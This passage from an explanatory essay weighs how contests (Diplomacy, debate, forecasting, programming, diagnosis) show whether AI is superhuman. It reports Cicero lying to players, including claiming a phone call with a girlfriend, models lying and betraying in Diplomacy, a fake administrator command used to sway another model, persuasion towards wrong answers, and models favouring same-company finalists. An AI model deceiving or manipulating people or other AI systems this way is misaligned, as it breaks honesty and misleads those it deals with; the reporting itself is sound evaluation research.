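But a system can pass the checks without being better than a person, or even any good. A forecaster who answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question obeys the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, but the forecasts are useless. A superhuman system can also fail the checks, since a chess engine that beats every human player can still evaluate two equivalent positions differently.

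## Language games with a winner

In some games, players compete mainly by talking, yet the rules still determine who wins. A program has to influence other players with its messages, but nobody has to rate those messages, which avoids the problem of unreliable graders. The best-known example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. Before every turn the players negotiate in private, and then all their moves take effect at once. An attack often needs support from another player's units, so alliances are essential, but promises are not binding. A player wins by controlling a majority of the map's supply centres.

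### Cicero in an online league

In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league, where it negotiated with people in written English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people between August and October. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

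Seven players share the points in each game, so an average player scores 100/7, or about 14.3 percent. Luck has the greatest effect if one player takes all the points every time. In that case, an average player's score over 40 games has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{7} \times \tfrac{6}{7}}{40}} \approx 5.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Cicero finished about two standard errors above average even on that cautious assumption. It was very probably better than the typical league player, but second place among 19 regulars doesn't make it superhuman, and Bakhtin and colleagues claim only human-level play.

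Meta didn't tell the players that they were facing a program. The website warned in general terms that it took part in AI research, and Meta revealed Cicero's identity after the study. One player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody in the league identified Cicero. Secrecy probably matters more in Diplomacy than in chess, because six opponents who recognise a machine can refuse to ally with it or attack it together.

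Cicero combined a language model with a planning program. The planner predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far, and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing. The language model, trained on messages from 40,408 human games, then wrote a message to fit those moves. For example, if the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

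The planner also had to stay close to human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier program that learned from self-play and was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy without messages. It did poorly in games with several people because it had never learned what human allies expect. The claim that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman rests on its wins against programs that had beaten people. That inference is much weaker in Diplomacy, because a program could beat every other program and still fail to form alliances with people.

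### How much the talking contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero again in 24 games and told the players beforehand that they would face a computer. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

That record is less one-sided than it looks, because copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have been expected to win about 14 games, and would have won 20 or more only about 1 percent of the time. Cicero was therefore probably the better player, unless its copies cooperated more easily with one another than with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that its strategy is superhuman.

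They don't think the same of its conversation. Before each negotiation, the players entered the moves they planned to make. The researchers counted a message as persuasive if the recipient then made a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan.

| Measure | Cicero's messages to people | People's messages to people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that recipients took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
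| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero. They also suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken fewer promises. The broken-promise figures in the last row are the least reliable, because only about half of the cases that the researchers' software flagged were real.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers but only three could send messages. In some games those three wrote normally, in some they could discuss only moves, and in others they sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication was worth 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres. These results show that a program can win a language game mostly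 through skills other than language, though Cicero might not have won the league with random messages, since a person might refuse to deal with an ally who talks nonsense.

A win in Diplomacy therefore shows that a player's talk and strategy together were good enough to beat those opponents, but not that the messages were true. Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) gives examples of it breaking agreements and planning with Germany to trick England. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That lie may have helped it win by making it seem human.

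A win also does not measure how well the messages were written. Bakhtin and colleagues had to ask Diplomacy experts to judge that, using messages from 126 situations. The experts rated 37 percent of Cicero's unfiltered messages as notably good by the standards of an average human, compared with 21 percent for a language model that was given neither the board state nor the plan.

### Tournaments between language models

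General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Larger models generally did better, but instructions also mattered. Devstral-Small went from three wins in ten games to nine in ten after the researchers told it to play more aggressively.

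The researchers also compared two of the strongest models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with and without messages. On the researchers' scale, which rewards survival, territory and early wins, o3 led by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. That is plausible, but given the p-values they report, the change in the lead could easily be due to chance.

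In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over opponents that all considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey worked about as often as the best of these methods, and it improved the recipient's attitude more than twice as much. A person would probably dismiss such a command. Winning this way shows that a model can manipulate a particular language model, but it is little evidence of how well the model negotiates with people.

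Deception was also effective in a public contest described in Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025). The most successful models lied to and betrayed the others. Some games, such as Werewolf, are built around lying. Most players are villagers who must identify a few hidden werewolves through discussion and vote them out. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) recommends such contests partly because they need no human graders.

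*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning 92 percent of their games. In one game, a teammate suggested that Astra's lead player, the Demon, pretend to have a power that detects evil players and accuse him. The Demon did so, and the good team executed the teammate, confirmed that he had been evil, and trusted the Demon until the evil team won.

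The coordination is impressive, but the teammates were copies of the same model, which may have made their plans unusually easy for each other to predict. The ratings don't measure how well Astra would coordinate with a human partner or play against an experienced human group.

In other contests, the winner depends on a vote. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models hold private conversations and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. The study ran 999 games with 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent, compared with the 14 percent an average player would win.

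The rating system extends Bradley–Terry to more than two players. If each player has a strength λ, then

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_7}$$

GPT-5.5 had a strength of 5.64 and the runner-up, GPT-5.2, had a strength of 3.10, so GPT-5.5 should finish ahead of GPT-5.2 about 64 percent of the time.

Although the players' names were hidden, an eliminated model was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own company. The figure was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and too small to distinguish from chance for Anthropic's. Suppose two finalists are evenly matched and one of the five voters comes from the same company as the first. That vote decides the result only if the other four split two against two, which happens three times in eight. An extra 15.7 points therefore raises the first finalist's chance of winning from 50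 to about 56 percent. This bias can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over OpenAI's other models, but it could favour a company that enters many models. Murphy acknowledges that the bias calls the rating model into question, because a player's strength is supposed to be the same whoever else is playing.

None of these tournaments between models included a human player, so, like Chatbot Arena's votes, they can only rank models against one another.

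### Games without a clear winner

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so it is clear what counts as playing better. Many real negotiations aren't like that, because both sides can gain from a good deal or lose from a failed one.

The economist Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, uses the centipede game to discuss the problem. Two players take turns, and each can either stop the game and take the larger share of the money or let it continue. Suppose the first player can stop on the first turn, taking \$2 and leaving nothing. If the first player continues, the second can take \$3 and leave \$1. Both amounts grow by a dollar each turn, until on the tenth turn the second player can take \$11 and leave \$9. If neither player stops, the first gets \$12 and the second \$10.

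On the tenth turn, the player does better by stopping, since \$11 is more than \$10. The player on the ninth turn can foresee this and should stop, taking \$10 instead of \$9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so two perfectly rational players who expect each other to reason this way would stop on the first turn. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn much more.

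A program that always stops at its first chance would beat every patient human by \$2, earning \$2 when it moved first and \$3 when it moved second. Two people who kept going until the eighth turn would earn \$9 and \$7. The program would therefore be one of the worst players at making money, even though it would finish ahead of its opponent in every game.

Ismail's definition of a superhuman general program tries to cover both aims. The program must outscore a representative human in at least one game and never be outscored in any. Experts must also judge that its strategy is not below average in any game. Ismail accepts that this condition is subjective and compares the experts to boxing judges. Without it, a program that always stops could qualify as superhuman at the centipede game.

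From this definition Ismail proves that no superhuman program can exist if people can read its strategy and play the best response, while the program can't predict them. A program that usually stops on the first turn earns too little to count as average. If it often continues, a person who knows its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and earn more than it does. The theorem has little bearing on actual contests, since opponents rarely know each other's complete strategy. The definition is more useful because it shows why beating the opponent isn't enough in such games.

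An evaluator can do without experts by comparing how much money the program and people earn. Ismail relies on published experiments to decide what counts as below average. But this comparison depends on the other players. A program that continues for many turns would earn a lot with trusting people and very little against opponents who stop early.

*Welfare Diplomacy* changes the rules of Diplomacy so that players must choose between conquest and spending on their own populations, and it measures the players' total welfare. Language models achieved high welfare, but aggressive opponents could exploit them.

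Vaccaro and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a large 2025 competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Warm negotiators did well overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. An organiser can pick one of these goals and declare a winner, but a client who cares about the other might prefer a negotiator that lost.

### Persuasion and debate

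Persuasion contests are a borderline case. The result is a change in a listener's opinion, so nobody has to judge how good the arguments were. But unlike checkmate, a change in opinion can vary with the audience and the topic.

In February 2019 in San Francisco, IBM's Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies in a debate with Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more support won. Natarajan won because support for subsidies fell from 79 to 62 percent, while opposition rose from 13 to 30 percent. The rule made the program's task harder, since it could gain at most 21 points while Natarajan could gain 87. The program would have won if the result had depended on which side taught the audience more, since 58 percent chose the program on that question and 20 percent chose Natarajan.

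Later experiments used many more listeners but weaker human opponents. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people each debate either another participant or GPT-4 in a short online session. Participants rated their agreement with the topic from one to five before and after the debate. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

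With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side by 81 percent (95 percent interval 26 to 161 percent), compared with a human opponent who had no such details. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64 percent of the time, leaving out ties, which is the score expected of a chess player with a lead of about 100 Elo points. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was too small to rule out chance. The human opponents were ordinary participants recruited online, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could beat a champion debater.

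In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues made the human persuaders try harder by offering them a bonus for succeeding. Each persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with someone taking a quiz and tried to steer that person towards an answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The study had 1,242 participants.

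| Persuader's task | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Steer towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Because the quiz had known answers, this study could measure persuasion and correctness separately. Counting only changed minds would have given Claude equal credit for persuading people of right and wrong answers. Claude's advantage was about three times as large when it argued for a wrong answer as when it argued for a right one. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, its listeners scored 12 percentage points higher when it argued for right answers and 15 points lower when it argued for wrong ones.

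Both experiments used models that are now old, so they provide little evidence about how persuasive the best current models are. They also cover only a small part of what people mean by "persuasive", and a program could be superhuman on one test of persuasion and mediocre on another. Shifting someone's view of an unfamiliar topic is much easier than changing a political belief they have held for decades, and giving an opinion on a questionnaire is a smaller commitment than donating money or changing careers. The result may also depend on whether the speaker knows anything about the listener and whether the listener knows that the speaker is a machine.

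A fairer contest against champion debaters would assign listeners at random, have both debaters argue both sides of many questions, and measure the listeners' opinions again weeks later. If the program won consistently, it would be superhuman at changing the opinions of similar listeners under those conditions. Someone would still have to check whether the listeners' new opinions were true.

### From many games to open-ended work

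Winning many games without training specifically for them is better evidence of general ability than winning one, because a program that wins one game may be useless at everything else, as chess engines are. Several projects test language models on many games they weren't specifically trained to play.

Kaggle, a competition website owned by Google, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in 2025. Language models first played one another at chess, and Google promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* to add Go, poker and video games later. In February 2026 the organisers added Werewolf and poker. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Werewolf is meant to test communication, negotiation and handling ambiguity, skills that AI assistants need when they work with people. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in both chess and Werewolf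 at the time. Google's involvement is less worrying because its staff don't grade the answers, but the choice of games and instructions can still favour some models.

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a general intelligence should be able to learn any game that people would design and enjoy, because people design games as small versions of real activities. As a first step, they used a language model to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people tested and corrected each one. They had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes a game, and compared them with seven AI models. The models couldn't react in real time, so the games paused every second to let them choose their moves.

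The best model scored 8.5 percent of the median human score. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games, and on most of the rest they reached 10 to 30 percent of the human median. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

The 8.5 percent figure depends partly on how the researchers combined the games. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, and they raised any score below 1 percent to 1 percent. A model that scored 25 percent on two-thirds of the games and the minimum on the rest would get

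$$25^{2/3} \times 1^{1/3} \approx 8.5$$

An ordinary average of the same scores would be 17 percent. With a minimum of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the geometric mean would fall to about 4 percent. The models were clearly far behind either way, but "8.5 percent of human performance" isn't a natural measure of the gap.

Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A newer model that scored 100 percent would match the median of about ten people who had played the game for two minutes, which is far short of beating a specialist who had practised for years. Most of the games also test little language.

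There is some evidence that game results reflect broader ability. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, models' scores correlated at 0.65 with their Chatbot Arena ratings. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* analyses about 38,000 matches across 30 games, including some with human players, and uses the results to predict how well models solve math problems. It distinguishes wins in properly finished games from wins because the opponent ran out of time or kept making illegal moves. Without that distinction, a model could look like a good negotiator merely because it follows formatting instructions.

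These correlations come from comparing models with one another. Newer and larger models tend to be better at many things, so a model that plays Diplomacy well will probably also write better reports than a weak model. But a model that beats every human at Diplomacy wouldn't necessarily write better reports than every human.

The selection of games creates another gap. Ying and colleagues kept only games that a person could play within a few minutes, that needed little specialised knowledge and that had a numerical score. Writing a legal brief or planning a research project would meet none of these criteria. Adding more games wouldn't close the gap, because each would also need a score.

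## Contests scored by events, known answers or tests

Some useful work can be scored against an event, a known answer or a test. Later events show how good a forecast was, many difficult medical cases end with a confirmed diagnosis, and a computer program passes or fails its tests. An evaluator can give people and machines the same task and compare their scores. In mathematics, proofs can be scored with a proof checker, a program that verifies every step.

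Each contestant does the task alone, and the evaluator compares the scores. A person therefore can't win by luring a program into a trap, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

Researchers have developed this method furthest in forecasting. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and recording which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who forecast much better and called them superforecasters. Questions about the future are also good tests for language models, because answers that nobody knows yet can't be in their training data.

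### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast probability and the outcome into a number. Forecasts need one because an event that happens doesn't make an 80 percent forecast right or wrong. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they really believe.

The most obvious scoring rule, which gives forecasters points equal to the probability they assigned to whatever happened, isn't proper. Someone who believes that rain has a 70 percent chance, and says so, expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. The same person would expect 0.70 points by claiming to be certain of rain.

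The log score removes this incentive. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the score is

$$S = 100 \ln p$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a score of $100\,[\,p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,]$, which is highest when q equals p.

Suppose forecaster A gives rain an 80 percent chance and forecaster B gives it 60 percent.

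| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | −22 | −161 |
| B's score | −51 | −92 |
| A's lead over B | 29 | −69 |

One day can't show which forecaster is better, because either can win it. Over many such days, A will win overall if it rains on more than 71 percent of them.

Log scores also underlie the model rankings in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, a page on a forecasting website that has collected more than 3.2 million predictions. For contests, Metaculus uses a peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

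$$\text{peer score}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \ln p_j\right)$$

Here N is the number of forecasters. If three people assign probabilities of 80, 60 and 40 percent to an event that happens, their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score. But like an Elo rating, a peer score depends on who else is in the pool.

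### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has run contests between its professional forecasters and bots, programs that search for news and then prompt language models for probabilities. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

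The main comparison is between two teams. For a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The organisers picked the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals hadn't answered. This avoids the kind of bias that private testing can cause on Chatbot Arena.

The head-to-head score is the difference between the teams' log scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series. The last column of the table converts each lead into the extra probability that the professionals gave, on average, to the actual outcome. The conversion is approximate because Metaculus scores questions about quantities slightly differently.

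| Contest | Professionals' lead per question | Extra probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 points | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' large lead of mid-2025 had nearly disappeared by the next contest. But in spring 2026 they still outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions. Two equal teams would produce a split that favourable to the professionals only about once in 200 attempts, so the professionals would have won clearly if each question had counted as one game. The log score was almost level because the bots often won by larger margins. The log score is the better measure for anyone who acts on the forecasts, since a confident mistake does more harm than a slight one. The result can depend heavily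 on the scoring rule, which evaluators must fix before the contest.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the spring. In the summer, Wilson reports, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Pooling helped the bots because some of their errors cancelled out. In the spring, the best single bot scored 4.51 points below the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below it. Including weak bots hurt the score, and a team of all 274 summer entrants finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

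The best human therefore still finished slightly ahead of the best bot in both contests, although the order among ten professionals and the leading bots depends partly on luck.

### How many questions would settle it

The bots' average score in spring 2026 was −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, and since there were 99 questions, the gap on a single question had a standard deviation of about 1.8 × √99 ≈ 18 points. If σ is that standard deviation and d is the true gap, the number of questions needed for the gap to equal two standard errors is

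$$n \approx \left(\frac{2\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

In the second quarter of 2025, when the two teams disagreed more, the standard deviation was about 42 points.

| True gap per question | Questions needed if σ = 18 | Questions needed if σ = 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 13 | 70 |
| 5 | 53 | 280 |
| 1.25 | 840 | 4,500 |
| 0.26 | 19,500 | 103,000 |

These are minimum figures. A contest of that size would reach the threshold only about half the time, and reaching it four times in five would take about twice as many questions.

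The summer result is even less conclusive than its small gap suggests. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so confirming a true lead of 0.26 points would take a contest about 600 times as long. Hardly anyone needs to detect a lead that small, though, and 500 or 600 questions would probably be enough to detect a five-point lead.

Metaculus warns against treating a result near zero as a tie, but the two 2026 contests together limit how far apart the teams can be. Their precision-weighted average puts the professionals 1 point ahead, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 points ahead to 2 behind. In mid-2025, the low end of the interval was an 11-point lead for the professionals.

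### Winning the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. An AI system backed by the company Preseen finished third in spring 2026. On 20 August, late in the summer season, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, according to the leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished the summer season in the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

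De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI forecasting, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

The Cup is weaker evidence of superiority than it seems, because a single question can be worth more than the 40 points that separated first and second place in August. A forecaster who gives 95 percent to an event that everyone else puts at 60 percent gains 46 points if it happens. The winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilful.

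Competing for first place also weakens the scoring rule by giving forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one question remains, two forecasters both believe that the event has an 80 percent chance, and one of them is 20 points behind. If both say 80 percent, the trailing forecaster is certain to finish behind. If the trailing forecaster says 99 percent instead, they gain 21 points on the leader when the event happens, which is enough to overtake them four times in five. The exaggeration lowers the trailing forecaster's expected score but makes winning far more likely. Average scores over many questions are therefore a better guide to skill than who won.

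Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer another kind of score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a claim by the founder of a forecasting company that its AI turned \$35 into \$2 million on the market Kalshi over seven months, a 57,000-fold gain. If every bet had been fair, the chance of multiplying a stake that much would be at most 1 in 57,000. Many people try their luck with small stakes and those who lose rarely talk about it, but luck still looks like a poor explanation if the founder's figures are right. But the profit doesn't show that the AI forecasts better than a superforecaster, because a program can also make money by reacting to news before other traders do, and its opponents are whoever happens to be betting.

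### Comparing forecasts from different years

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters directly. It starts from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25. The project then converts the Brier score B into an index:

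$$\text{index} = 100\,(1 - \sqrt{B})$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50 percent scores 50. In October 2026, Harford reported 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced the result in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville explains that "parity" means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable.

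The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering new ones. Harford points out that some questions are much easier than others, and that ForecastBench acknowledges its correction for difficulty becomes less reliable over time. This is like comparing ratings from two chess pools that have hardly played each other. A 0.1-point gap means little if the correction could be wrong by several points. The institute is gathering new human forecasts, which should allow a better comparison.

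Metaculus avoids this problem by having both sides answer the same questions in the same season, so its contests are better evidence of how the best people and programs compare now.

### When outcomes are related, late or missing

Events can also provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, compared its forecasters with a betting market on 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming the Democrat Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, the scores would worsen to 0.108 and 0.130.

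One late result could therefore raise the superforecasters' error by a quarter. The two totals imply that the superforecasters gave Peltola about a 68 percent chance of winning and the market gave her about 73 percent, so the market would score more accurately on that race if she won.

The 16 races also weren't independent tests. In Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrats better chances than the market did, and the Democrats won all three. Those races account for about three-quarters of the superforecasters' lead. A national swing towards the Democrats could have decided all three, which would make the result closer to one correct guess than to three. AI contests with many questions about one war or one company have the same problem.

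Some forecasting questions never get an answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional ones as a remaining challenge, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. After the election, no one can learn what would have happened if the other side had won. Decisions often depend on such comparisons, so a system could rank first in every forecasting contest without anyone having tested the kind of advice a government most needs.

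### Programming finals

Programming contests give their results within hours. In the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share a computer and have five hours to solve about a dozen problems. The judges run each submitted program on hidden test cases, and a program that fails any of them gets no credit.

At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest finals in Baku, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 under the same time limit, 11 on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth. Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini solved 10, including one that no human team solved. Both companies competed in a separate AI track that did not affect the students' ranking.

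OpenAI's score of 12 out of 12 beat every student team, but ICPC's rules exclude most of the world's best programmers because they are no longer students. A perfect score also can't show how large the lead is, as with AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win.

The heuristic division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo had stronger individual opponents and a more open-ended score. An OpenAI system competed against 12 human finalists who had qualified through a year of contests. The contestants spent ten hours on one optimisation problem, which was to plan the movements of robots on a grid. Such problems have too many possible solutions for anyone to find the best one, so an automatic scorer measures how good each solution is, and contestants can keep improving their solutions.

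The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, scoring about 9.5 percent higher than the OpenAI system, which came second. The system beat the other 11 finalists, so it was already performing at the level of the world's best. But the contest had only one problem, and another problem might have suited a different contestant. Both the ICPC and AtCoder results date from 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced them.

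### Diagnoses with a published answer

In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against generalist physicians. Both sides worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

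Contestants are scored on their final diagnosis in each case, so nobody has to judge the quality of their reasoning. But two correct answers can use different words. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which one language model held the case file and revealed findings only when the contestant asked for them, and another compared the contestant's final answer with the published diagnosis. Judging whether two phrases name the same disease is much easier than making the diagnosis, so this method leaves less room for error than asking graders which treatment plan looks better.

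The human baseline is the weaker part of the comparison. In the 2025 version, 21 physicians averaged 20 percent without search engines or reference books, which doctors normally have. The 2026 study addressed that objection, and the system still led by a wide margin. But journals publish very hard cases because they are unusual, and a generalist who met one in practice would probably refer the patient to a specialist. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases of this kind better than generalists do. To show that it is superhuman at this task, Microsoft would have to test it against the best diagnosticians, preferably with the relevant specialists available to help them.

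The emergency cases are a fairer test of a generalist, and the gap on them was smaller but still 33 percentage points. Neither set tests whether a doctor can notice how ill a patient looks or get an accurate history from a frightened person.

### When the answer key is wrong

Scoring against known answers works only if people recorded those answers correctly. In a 2023 paper on claims of superhuman language understanding, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues found mistakes in the answer keys of popular benchmarks. Such mistakes can reverse a ranking.

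Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50. A person who answers every question correctly scores 950. A model trained on answers from the same annotators might match 940 of the 950 correct entries and copy 30 of the 50 mistakes, scoring 970. The model would look superhuman because it had learned the annotators' errors, although it gave 40 wrong answers and the person gave none.

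Declerck and colleagues also criticised the human scores. Besides relying on poorly paid online workers, benchmark developers often tested people on a small sample of the questions but programs on the full set. If people answer 90 of 100 sampled questions correctly, the 95 percent interval for their accuracy runs from about 84 to 96 percent. A program that scores 92 percent on the full test may be no better than those people.

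No later event automatically exposes an error in an answer key, as it can with a wrong forecast. Evaluators therefore have to recheck the questions on which strong contestants disagree with the key, which brings expert judgment back into the score.

### TasteVal and the work nobody scores

A contest can also measure the resources a contestant uses to reach a result. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well people and models choose experiments in AI research. Contestants designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, which separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

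Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that growth was steady, models would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before reaching this level.

Choosing the best human attempt on each task favours the humans, so the result is stronger than a comparison with the average expert would be. But the 24 experts may not have included the world's best, and a lead averaged over eight tasks could come mostly from a few of those tasks.

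TasteVal measures more of a researcher's job than a programming contest does, but the contestants still received their tasks from someone else. A researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on, and it may take years to find out whether that decision was right.

The same limit applies to the other contests. A program can pass every hidden test and still be almost impossible for a colleague to maintain. A forecast can be accurate without any explanation of what would change it. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from experts and decision makers thinking a problem through together. GDPval's graders could take such qualities into account, though not very reliably.

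### How the contests compare with a match

The following table compares the contests with the four requirements for a match certificate.

| Contest | Win condition | Human opponents | Conditions | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus professionals and bots, 2026 | Events and a log-based score | Ten professional forecasters | Same questions, with human forecasts hidden | Two contests, enough to rule out a large gap |
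| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Events and peer scores | Open field | Open entry | One season |
| ForecastBench | Events and an adjusted Brier score | Superforecasters | Different questions in different years | Limited by the difficulty correction |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | Hidden tests | The best university teams | Same problems and time limit, separate track | 12 problems |
| AtCoder finals, 2025 | Automatic score | 12 qualified finalists | Same problem and ten-hour limit | One problem |
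| Microsoft diagnosis study, 2026 | Published diagnoses | Generalists with reference materials | Simulated cases | Wide margins on two sets of cases |
| TasteVal, 2026 | Computing power needed | Best attempts from 24 recruited experts | Fixed coding agent | Eight tasks |

The AtCoder finals come closest to a championship match, because the human opponents had qualified through a season of contests and scoring the programs required no judgment. Their main weakness is the small number of problems, which the organisers could increase. More cases would add little to Microsoft's comparison because its margins are already wide, but stronger opponents could change those margins. In forecasting, Metaculus already has good opponents and a good scoring rule, and mostly needs more questions and time for their outcomes to be known.
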